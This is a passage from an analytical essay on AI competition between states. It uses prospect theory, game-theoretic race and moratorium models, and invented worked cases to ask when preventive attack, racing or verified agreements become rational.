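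Many civilian discoveries also have military uses, which makes the guarantee hard to define. A model that would not plan an invasion might still design robots or materials that made one possible. Banning all such research would reduce the wealth available to share. Making the restriction permanent would also be dangerous, because people may need to correct mistakes in a model's goals.

Restrictions on weapons could be simpler. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", Drexler's idea of weapons that their owner can use only for defense. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory needs only to track its location. Building one that works only after an enemy attack is harder, because it would have to detect who started the war and its owner has a reason to feed it false data. Neither missile would reassure a rival if its owner also had many ordinary weapons.

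*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make believable commitments that people cannot, for instance by following bargaining rules that others can audit. The model assumes that these commitments are fully believable, so it does not show how a suspicious government could check them. Firm commitments can also prevent a deal. If one system commits to taking at least 50 percent of a resource and the other commits to taking at least 70 percent, no division satisfies both.

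### Verifying an agreement

Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable test exists for dangerous behavior by AI. Methods for examining a model's internal workings cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Governments may find it easier to check whether a rival is developing more capable AI than to check how that AI would behave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could help enforce limits on research under a proposed treaty that would also control chips.

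*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) calculates when two countries would agree to pause AI development and pay for inspections. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by complying.

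The agreement becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. At the beginning of the pause, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years, it would need less than six. Inspectors would therefore have to find cheating faster, and after about 19 months this would cost more than the countries were willing to pay. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, it would never start. These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

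A richer future could make inspections more worthwhile. If survival and control are worth ten times as much in Gan's formulas, while the costs of development and inspection stay the same, the required chance of discovery rises to 56 percent. But each country then gains 9.6 from cooperating instead of 1.5, which can justify more than six times as much inspection. The agreement can hold with only about 2.3 months to respond, compared with 6.9 months in the original example. A country caught breaking the agreement loses the benefits of cooperation, and unlike a fixed bond, this penalty grows with the stakes.

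The main objection is that discovering a broken promise helps only if the other country can still respond. If a state already has a decisive strategic advantage, proof that it broke its promise may come too late. Inspections are therefore better suited to a promise not to seek dominance than to a promise to share after achieving it.

Even before that point, a country may want inspections to do more than deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country that cheated despite the inspections would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much inspection at the start of the pause, which neither country would be willing to pay for. Inspections can also expose military secrets or show a rival where to attack. Gan counts only their financial cost, but cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this danger helps explain why arms control agreements are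 rare.

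## Finding out what leaders compare their prospects with

A state can keep a promise to share and still disappoint its rival. If the future is worth 1,000 and the rival holds 0.5 today, a 10 percent share would make the rival 200 times as rich. But if the rival's government had expected half, it might see its 100 as a loss of 400. The basic test leaves out such comparisons because it includes only what each side ends up with.

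Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people make risky choices. In this theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. People are therefore usually cautious when they stand to gain but will gamble to avoid a likely loss.

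Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students. A certain gain of $100 was about as attractive as a 71 percent chance of winning $200, but a certain loss of $100 was about as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. With their median estimates, the value of a gain or loss of size x is

gain: x^0.88

loss: −2.25 × x^0.88

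A gain of 100 is worth about 57.5 units and a loss of 100 about −129.5. Later research supports a slightly lower weight on losses. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

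### When an enormous gain looks like a loss

Suppose V is 1,000 and a state holds 0.5 today. Its rival offers it 100 for certain. If it attacks instead, it has a 20 percent chance of getting 500 and an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Both options are worth 100 on average, so a leader who follows the linear test is indifferent if the fixed cost is zero. A leader who follows the 1992 value function may not be, and the choice depends on the reference point:

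| Leader's reference point | Value of accepting 100 | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (today's holdings) | 57 | 46 | Accept |
| 100 (the offer) | 0 | −65 | Accept |
| 300 | −238 | −251 | Accept |
| 500 (half of the future) | −438 | −427 | Attack |

A leader who compares an offer of 100 with what the state has today sees a huge gain and has no reason to gamble with it. A leader who already expects 500 sees the same offer as a certain loss of 400, and prefers a gamble that might avoid any loss. Leaders start to prefer the gamble when their reference point reaches about 390. Expecting abundance can therefore make an attack more attractive, even though accepting the offer would make the state vastly richer than it is today. Drexler makes a related point in his footnote about the two incomes.

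The leader in the last row, who expects 500, attacks because losing 500 feels less than 25 percent worse than losing 400. The extra weight on losses does not affect this choice, because no outcome is a gain for this leader and the factor of 2.25 therefore multiplies both options equally. Loss aversion matters more for a leader who expects 100, because attacking then puts a sure thing at risk for a possible gain.

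The leader who measures gains and losses from today's position needs about a 25 percent chance of success to attack, while the leader who expects 500 needs about 18 percent. Raising the offer from 100 to 112 would dissuade the second leader. The reference point can decide a close case, but with these estimates it would rarely outweigh a large difference in average payoffs.

So far the calculation has weighted each outcome by its actual probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. By their estimates, people treat a 20 percent chance of a gain as if it were about 26 percent. With this adjustment, the leader who compares outcomes with today's position also attacks, because attacking scores 61 and not attacking scores 57. For the leader who expects 500, the margin in favor of attacking is wider, at −357 to −438.

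More recent averages restore the difference between the two leaders. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters. Their averages imply exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so people's sensitivity declines faster than in the 1992 study. I combined these exponents with their averages for probability weighting and the newer loss weight. The leader who counts from today then accepts the offer, which scores about 22 against 17 for attacking. The leader who expects 500 chooses to attack, which scores about −115 against −138 for the offer. But the estimates vary greatly between studies, partly because different ways of asking about risk produce different answers, so a gap of a few units is not enough to predict a war.

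V affects the decision through what leaders have come to expect. If a leader always expects half of the future, a larger V does not change the choice. When V rises from 1,000 to a million and the offer stays at a tenth of V, both options become worse by the same factor. But a government that doubts forecasts of abundance still compares offers with what it has today, and may be delighted by one that a government that believes the forecasts would find insulting.

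### Whether expectations set the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman's theory does not specify what people use as their reference point. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if she is richer than before. Similarly, missing a concert disappoints only those who expected to go.

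In this model, preferences take time to adjust to new beliefs. A person who learns five minutes in advance that a long-expected $100 will not arrive changes her forecast at once but still feels the loss. This suggests that a sudden AI breakthrough is more dangerous than one the weaker state has expected for years. A government that has had time to expect 100 will find the offer much easier to accept than one that expected 500 last month.

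*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, gives an example of the same pattern. A person can pay $55 to insure against an even chance of losing $100. She takes the gamble if she had expected to lose nothing, but buys the insurance if she had expected to pay for it, because the $55 then no longer feels like a loss.

The model also assumes that people forecast correctly. A leader who correctly foresaw domination would not expect half of the future, so the dangerous reference point requires a surprise or overconfidence. Two overconfident governments could easily have incompatible expectations. If one expects 900 and the other 500, any division of 1,000 leaves at least one of them with a loss.

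Experiments have given mixed support to the idea that expectations set the reference point. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009), Abeler, Falk and colleagues found that people worked longer when they expected to earn more. But Heffetz and List (2011) gave people different chances of owning a mug or a pen, and found no evidence that expectations alone made them prefer the item they were more likely to get. In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017), higher expectations did not steadily raise effort, contrary to the theory's prediction.

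One possible reason is that a belief has to sink in before it affects choices. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* reports four experiments that gave people visual or physical impressions of the probabilities as well as numbers. The results supported the theory better than earlier results had, at least in experiments about ownership. If the same is true of governments, a forecast of a thousandfold gain may barely change a leader's reference point until factories and tax revenues begin to grow.

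Another explanation is that people differ in how they weigh gains and losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, first measured this for each of 1,524 participants, and then changed what they could expect. About a quarter weighed gains more heavily than losses. The theory predicts that these people will respond to higher expectations in the opposite way from everyone else, so an average over both groups can hide the effect. Once the researchers took these differences into account, they found strong evidence that expectations matter. In one of the two experiments, however, the participants who weighed gains more heavily did not respond in the opposite direction.

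Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, tested which of several reference points people use. They offered 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova prizes of up to a week's salary. More than 60 percent seemed to judge outcomes against either what they already had or the largest amount they could be sure of getting. Only about 20 percent used their expectations. In the AI example, the first two rules give reference points of 0.5 and 100, and both lead to peace. If leaders resemble these participants, a reference point of 500 may be unusual.

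The largest doubt is whether the reference point matters much when the stakes are as large as those of a war over the future. Kőszegi and Rabin add the feeling of gain or loss to the ordinary satisfaction that people get from what they consume. They show that, under reasonable conditions, the reference point has only a minor effect on how a person evaluates very large gambles, because ordinary satisfaction dominates.

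Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility expects 500, and a failed attack would leave the state with 0.05, a tenth of what it has today, as in earlier examples. Accepting the rival's offer of 100 is a loss of 1.61 units of satisfaction, and a failed attack is a loss of 9.21. An 80 percent chance of the larger loss is far worse than the certain smaller one, so this leader accepts the offer. Now suppose the rival offers nothing, so the state keeps only its present 0.5 if it doesn't attack. A leader with no reference point would attack if the chance of success were above 25 percent, as in the earlier example. For a leader who expects 500, keeping 0.5 is a loss of 6.91 units and a failed attack is still a loss of 9.21. Applying the 0.88 exponent to these losses lowers the required chance only slightly, to about 22 percent. The reference point is therefore most dangerous in a leader who values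 resources almost linearly.

### What studies of past leaders have found

Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why declining states take risks. In *Loss Aversion, Framing, and Bargaining* (1996), Jack Levy argued that leaders who see decline as a certain loss may choose a risky preventive war, even if its average outcome is worse than peace. He also argued that people adjust to gains faster than to losses. A state that seizes territory soon thinks of it as its own, while the previous owner still hopes to recover it. Both may then take risks to avoid what each considers a loss.

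An AI lead could have a similar effect. Suppose the leading state has come to expect 900, but its rival is about to catch up, which would leave each with 500. An attack would preserve the 900 if it worked and leave the attacker with nothing if it failed. Under the 1992 value function, the leading state needs a 60 percent chance of success to prefer attacking if it compares outcomes with today's 0.5, but only 51 percent if it compares them with 900. This lower threshold adds somewhat to the danger Burdette and Demelash identified, that a state will attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI.

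In *Balancing Risks* (2004), Jeffrey Taliaferro argued that great powers intervene in distant regions, and persist when the interventions go badly, mainly to avoid losing power or prestige. His cases include Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1905, Japan's decisions for war in 1940 and 1941, and the United States in Korea. The Japanese case fits prospect theory well, since Japan's leaders chose war with a much stronger enemy rather than give up their gains in China. But Monteiro and Debs explain the decision by Japan's dependence on foreign resources, without assuming that its leaders gave losses special weight.

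According to the encyclopedia article *Prospect theory*, Rose McDermott applied the theory to American decisions during the Suez crisis of 1956 and the U-2 spy plane crisis of 1960, and to the decisions to admit the Iranian shah in 1979 and to attempt a rescue of American hostages in Iran in 1980. McDermott argued that Jimmy Carter approved the dangerous rescue mission because his position was already bad and getting worse. The four cases support the general idea that losses encourage risk, but none was a preventive war, so they provide little evidence of how often this risk-taking leads a declining state to attack.

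In Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, leaders can have a reason to attack even if they are not loss averse. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), Copeland argued that a state that depends heavily on trade will favor peace if it expects the trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, peace becomes less valuable and war may look better, even while trade is still high. Governments should therefore pay attention to a dependent state's trade expectations as well as its current trade.

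In the basic test, Copeland's mechanism works through s. Suppose a state expects 30 percent of the future if it can keep buying its rival's AI services, and 5 percent if it cannot. If attacking is worth 25 percent, the state attacks once it thinks a cut-off is more than 20 percent likely, since 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 is 25. It may therefore attack even if it thinks the trade will probably continue. Under prospect theory, a state that is used to expecting 30 percent may also take a worse gamble to get it back than a state that never expected more than 5.

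Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In Copeland's theory, looser controls favor peace if China expects them to last. If the United States tightened them again, China might be more aggrieved than if it had never had access to the chips.

### Choosing the reference point after the fact

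The main objection to this research is that scholars often identify the reference point only after they know what the leader did. If a president takes a risk, a historian can usually find something the president was afraid of losing, and if the president is cautious, something that was going well. Using the table of reference points, a scholar could explain an acceptance by saying that the leader expected 300 and an attack by saying that the leader expected 500, so no decision would count against the theory.

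Economists share the concern. Baillon and colleagues complain that a theory with no rule for choosing reference points leaves too much freedom in deriving predictions. Experimenters can reduce this freedom by giving people expectations in the laboratory and then observing what they do. Historians can instead establish a leader's reference point from documents written before the decision, then check whether the leader's later choices fit it.

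Historical cases have other weaknesses. Governments decide in groups whose members may have different reference points. Leaders rarely know the probabilities, so a choice that looks like a desperate gamble may reflect optimism about winning. Scholars tend to study crises in which somebody took a large risk, and may overlook declining powers that accepted their losses.

### How American and Chinese leaders describe AI leadership

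American officials often describe leadership in AI as something their country already has. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Trump's January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance. A government that thinks this way may see parity with China as a loss, even if parity would make Americans far richer than they are today.

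But Trump has also claimed that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests he thinks nobody has won yet. Allowing the sale of advanced chips to China is also hard to reconcile with a determination to protect the American lead above all else. Trump has domestic reasons to boast about American leadership, which he often mentions when arguing against regulation. His statements are moderate evidence that he sees a lead as American property, but weak evidence of how much he would risk to keep it.

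The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created and promoted nearly all the narrative of such a race. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so its position may be changing.

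China's 2017 AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese leaders may not have expected to reach that goal when they set it, but years of progress could lead them to expect it. They also speak of "national rejuvenation", which presents China as recovering a position it lost to foreign powers. If they use that historical position as their reference point, permanent American dominance would look like a loss to them even though China has never led the world in AI. But the slogan covers far more than AI, and it doesn't show what share of AI's gains Chinese leaders would accept.

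### Signs of a leader's reference point

Several kinds of evidence could show whether leaders count from what they have today or from a future they already expect:

| Evidence | Counting from today | Counting from an expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Private descriptions of AI leadership | Something to win or build | Something to keep or recover |
| Budgets | The government waits for AI revenue before spending it | The government borrows or promises benefits on the strength of it |
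| Response to a rival's progress | Officials are content if their own AI is improving | Officials see a narrower lead as a setback even if their own AI is improving |
| Response to an offer of 100 | They compare it with 0.5 | They compare it with 500 |

Budgets are better evidence than speeches because a government that plans around revenue it does not receive has to cover the shortfall. Leaders can also use speeches to mislead on purpose. A state that convinces its rival it will fight if offered less than half may get a better offer, so even leaders who would accept 100 have a reason to act insulted by it. Private records are more informative, especially if officials describe their prospects in the same way to different audiences. Analysts should collect this evidence before a crisis, when they do not yet know which choice they will have to explain.

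A leading state can also raise its rival's reference point by accident. If it promises 400, the rival comes to rely on this, and the state then cuts the offer to 100, the rival in the example narrowly prefers to attack. It would have accepted 100 if it had still been comparing its prospects with its position today.

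## Four worked cases, compared with published models of the AI race

Under the basic test, attacking is worthwhile when (w(1 − d) − s)V exceeds c. The four cases below are invented, and their numbers are not estimates of any real conflict.

- **A, limited sabotage.** A state uses cyberattacks on its rival's data centers. The only damage to the future is a short delay. The state can copy much of its rival's AI, so it would do fairly well even if dominated.
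- **B, general war with a tolerable alternative.** An attack would start a war that destroys most of the future's value. The state would do as well under domination as in case A.
- **C, automated war with fast rebuilding.** Machines would do the fighting and quickly replace what it destroyed. The state expects little if its rival becomes dominant.
- **D, general war with almost nothing left to the loser.** The war is the same as in case B, but a dominated state would get only 1 percent of the future.

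| Case | d | w | s | Attacker's share of the original future | Attacking pays if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 29.4% | 10.6c |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12% | never |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45% | 2.5c |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 12% | 9.1c |

How tempting each attack is also depends on c, which differs between cases, so the last column alone does not rank them. If c is 0.1 for cyberattacks (case A) and 10 for a general war (case D), attacking is worthwhile when V exceeds about 1.1 in case A and about 91 in case D.

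A d of 0.7 is much higher than the extinction forecasts alone would justify. It is consistent with a war that would probably end the rich future permanently, or with a leader who looks less than a century ahead.

### What decides each case

Case A depends mainly on w. A w of 0.3 could mean a one-in-three chance that the sabotage leads to an equal division of the future, with the rival otherwise dominating as before. Planners can easily overestimate w by treating a delay as a victory. If they are 90 percent sure they can disable the data centers for six months and count this as a 90 percent chance of an equal division, w comes to 0.47, and attacking seems worthwhile above 3.8c. But if the delay has only a 5 percent chance of leading to an equal division, w is 0.215 and the threshold is about 93c. If that chance is below about 1.4 percent, attacking is never worthwhile.

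The sabotage might also start a general war. Suppose such a war would leave the attacker with 0.25, half of the 0.5 it holds today, and the fixed cost is small enough to ignore. With V at 1,000, a leader who values resources linearly should accept a risk of war of up to 32 percent. A leader with logarithmic utility should accept up to about 12 percent when V is 10 but only about 4 percent when V is 1,000, so a richer future gives that leader a strong reason not to risk escalation.

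Cases B and D differ only in s, the leader's share of the future under domination. In both, war gives the attacker 12 percent of the original future, so a linear leader who expects more than that under domination should wait. If V is large enough, a leader who can't tell which case applies should attack if the chance of getting the 20 percent share is below 58 percent.

A common mistake is to count the rich future on only one side of the comparison. With V at 1,000 and c at 1, war in case B is worth 119 to the state and waiting is worth 200. An adviser who argued for war because 119 is more than 200 times what the state has today would be leaving out the value of waiting. In case C, attacking is worth 449 to the state and waiting is worth 50. An adviser might still argue against war there because it would destroy 100, a hundred times everything the world has now, while domination would take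 away nothing the state already holds. That argument leaves out the future that the state would lose by waiting.

The low level of destruction decides case C. Because the war would destroy only 10 percent of the future, the rival would have to promise 45 percent to make waiting the better choice. If the war destroyed 70 percent, as in the other two wars, a promise of 15 percent would be enough.

### Case D with logarithmic utility

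Under logarithmic utility, unlike linear utility, it matters a great deal whether a d of 0.7 means that a war would certainly destroy 70 percent of the future or that it has a 70 percent chance of destroying everything. Suppose the war in case D has a 70 percent chance of leaving the attacker with 0.25, and otherwise leaves it with 40 percent of V. Waiting is as good as attacking when

ln(sV) = 0.7 ln(0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.4V)

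which gives s = 0.288/V^0.7. Each tenfold increase in V cuts the share that the state needs to about a fifth of what it was.

| Value of the future (V) | Share needed, linear | Share needed, logarithmic | Amount the logarithmic share is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 12.2% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 0.23% | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 12.0% | 0.0018% | 18 |

When V is 1,000, the dominant state could keep more than 99.7 percent of the future and still leave its rival better off than a war would. This supports Drexler's view that abundance favors peace, even for a state that expects to be dominated. In case D, where s is 1 percent, a leader with logarithmic utility should attack when V is 10 but wait once V exceeds about 121. A leader with linear utility should attack either way, because the share it would need to prefer waiting never falls below 12 percent.

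As in earlier examples, abundance makes preventive war less attractive only if the dominated state receives a share of the growth. If that state would keep only the 0.5 it has today, a leader with logarithmic utility should attack once V exceeds about 6.3.

Averaging the outcomes before applying the utility function would hide all of this. With V at 1,000, the average result of the war is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 400, or about 120. Someone who took the logarithm of 120 would conclude that the state needs 12 percent of the future, about 50 times the correct figure. The 40 percent share may itself be an average. If it stands for a 40 percent chance of getting everything and a 60 percent chance of ending up with 0.25, the share needed falls to about 0.07 percent.

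The same correction can reverse case C. If w means an even chance of getting either all of the surviving future or 0.25, a leader with logarithmic utility needs only 1.5 percent of the future when V is 1,000, and so should accept the 5 percent on offer. If a successful war would instead guarantee half of what survives, the leader needs 45 percent and should attack. A government therefore can't use the logarithmic version until it knows which outcomes its estimate of w averages.

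### The prize and the catastrophe in models of a race

Most published models of AI competition are about the decision to race rather than to attack. Deciding whether to race still requires comparing a prize with a catastrophe, and the models' conclusions depend on how the two are related.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries in which one or the other is certain to develop AGI. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risks. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm that represents dangers such as losing control of AGI.

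Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. That increase is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and each expects 50 instead of the 60 it would expect if both held back. If the shared cost is 20, each country does best by doing what the other does.

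Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the RAND model, restraint is rational only if the shared loss is large enough and each country expects the other to hold back.

Making both prizes ten times larger raises the temptation to accelerate from 16 to 160. If the shared cost stays at 20, the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the cost also grows tenfold, the countries' best choices stay the same. The basic test has the same distinction between a fixed cost and a fraction destroyed. Abraham and colleagues assume that the cost is independent of the prizes and acknowledge that linking the two could change the countries' strategies.

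In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and ordinary AI earns income until then. With the original prizes and a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than holding back if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, holding back is stable as long as it earns at least about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close.

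Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the cost of a catastrophe to be larger than that. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty:

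| Cost of a catastrophe, with a safe win worth 1 | What the states do | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect | Safe Harmony |

When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce an outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This happens, for example, when the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike and the loss from a catastrophe is 3. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier. For evenly matched states, doubling this uncertainty lowers the two thresholds in the table to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

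The 15 percent figure is a weak point because it comes from surveys of researchers about AI in general, which did not compare racing with pausing. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, the cost needed for a stable pause between evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also assumes that one state eventually wins safely even if both pause, so its moratorium is a slower race, and an agreement to share control could be more attractive than the model suggests.

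Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits. This is reasonable evidence that experts and the public are worried, but much weaker evidence of how Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would compare a catastrophe with losing the race.

### Adding abundance to the moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues don't vary the size of the future, but their formulas make this easy. The states' choices depend on a single ratio, which is how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe win, divided by how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win. In the evenly matched example, both states race if the ratio is below 2.6, and both pause without needing to trust each other if it is above 9.9.

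Suppose the winner gets 90 percent of V and a catastrophe leaves each state with 0.05, a tenth of what it has today. The ratio then depends on the utility function and on what the loser receives:

| Utility and loser's share | V = 10 | V = 1,000 | V = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, loser gets 10% of V | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Logarithmic, loser gets 10% of V | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Logarithmic, loser gets 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

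States with linear utility race however rich the future is. States with logarithmic utility race when V is 10, but can agree to pause when V is 1,000, as long as the loser would get a share of the growth. If the loser would get only what it has today, a richer future pushes these states further toward racing. The loser's share therefore affects the decision to race much as it affects the decision to launch a preventive attack. Even when V is 1 million, though, the states will pause only if they trust each other.

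### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe may have no effect on a race. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and whichever deploys first becomes the leader. Let V be the prize, S the follower's share of it, q the chance that the AGI turns out to be safe, R the cost of ruin to each state, and I the leader's investment. The payoffs are:

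leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)R − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)R

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − q)R, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which position a state prefers. With S at zero, a state prefers to lead whenever qV exceeds I. Suppose q is 0.5, I is 1 and R is 10. Each state then wants to deploy first once V exceeds 2, but the leader's expected value is positive only once V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 5, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower 5. If R rises to 100, states still deploy once V exceeds 2, but the suicide region extends to a V of 102.

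An article from the Lowy Institute argues more simply that states race because they see guaranteed defeat as worse than a likely catastrophe. Tan's formulas don't require this ranking, since they value a safe defeat at zero and ruin below zero. A state still deploys because it expects its rival to deploy anyway, at the same level of safety, so holding back would not protect it.

This expectation is the model's most important assumption. Tan defends it by saying the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before it begins. But if holding back would persuade the rival to wait, or even to do more safety research, the loss from ruin would no longer cancel out.

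Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a more hopeful result by letting each side respond when the other stops. They model two firms but suggest the model may also apply to states. Developing AI further raises profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends them for both firms. A firm compares the percentage gain in profits with the risk of disaster. If the next step would raise all future profits by 5 percent but carried a 6 percent risk of ending them, the firm would prefer to stop, and multiplying every profit by a thousand would not change this. When firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology did not advance.

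That result also depends on trust. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to keep going no matter what, both race until there is a disaster. With a moderate level of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm can wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is to make a state post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. In the example, the collateral would have to be 20, twice the cost of ruin to each state. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but expects smaller amounts to help. The second is to share the prize. If the follower got about 45 percent, which is far more than the loser gets in any of the four cases, neither state would deploy until V reached 22, the point at which deployment becomes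 worthwhile for the two states together.

### From racing to attacking

The models differ most in what a larger catastrophe does:

| Model | Prize | Catastrophe | Effect of a larger catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | More for the winner than for the loser | A shared cost if either country accelerates | Mutual restraint becomes stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | A safe win, always worth 1 | A 15% risk if the winner raced | A pause becomes possible, then preferable |
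| Tan | Nearly everything for the leader | The same expected cost for leader and follower | No effect on when states deploy |
| Root | Economic growth, highest if both countries cooperate | Dangers that build up over time | Cooperation may become possible |

Tan's cancellation does not usually apply to a preventive attack, because a state that waits may avoid war. Tan makes this point with a nuclear first strike. If q is now the chance that the strike succeeds and waiting preserves the status quo, attacking is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (I + (1 − q)R)/q. With q at 0.5 and I at 1, raising R, the loss from ruin, from 10 to 100 raises this threshold from 12 to 102. The prospect of greater destruction therefore deters an attack, as in the basic test.

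The cancellation returns if a state thinks war is coming anyway, and this can make attacking the better choice even in case B, the one case where it otherwise never is. Suppose the state in case B expects its rival to attack later, in an equally destructive war that would leave it with 20 percent of what survived. If that war is certain, waiting is worth 6 percent of the future and attacking now is worth 12 percent. Attacking is then better however destructive the war is, because the same destruction happens either way. If the later war is uncertain and the fixed cost is negligible, attacking now is better once the chance of that war exceeds about 57 percent.

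Fear of a rival's carelessness can have a similar effect. In Tan's model, a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's deploys sooner, and the difference grows as ruin becomes worse. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 45 percent, it deploys when V is above 1 instead of 2. In case B, a state would have a reason to attack if it thought that its rival's AI had more than a 40 percent chance of destroying the future and that an attack would remove this danger.

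A state may also be able to race instead of attacking. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or think they can win. Case D shows why the last condition matters. If winning would bring 90 percent of the future and losing would leave 1 percent, a linear leader does better by racing than by attacking if its chance of winning is above about 12 percent. If the race also carried a 15 percent risk of losing everything, that threshold would rise to about 15 percent. A weaker state with a modest hope of catching up may therefore prefer to race, and may become more likely to attack when it loses that hope.

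Root's model comes closest to representing an attack. In its simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable.

Case A can produce the same dilemma. Suppose each act of sabotage destroys 2 percent of the future, and the state's share is 30 percent if it alone sabotages, 10 percent if only its rival does, and 20 percent if both do or neither does. Its payoffs as a percentage of the original future are then:

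| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 20% | 9.8% |
| State sabotages | 29.4% | 19.2% |

Sabotage is the state's better choice in both columns. The rival, which receives the rest, has the same incentive, so each sabotages the other and both end up with less than if neither had. A state that used case A's figures but ignored retaliation would expect to gain 9.4 percentage points and would instead lose 0.8.
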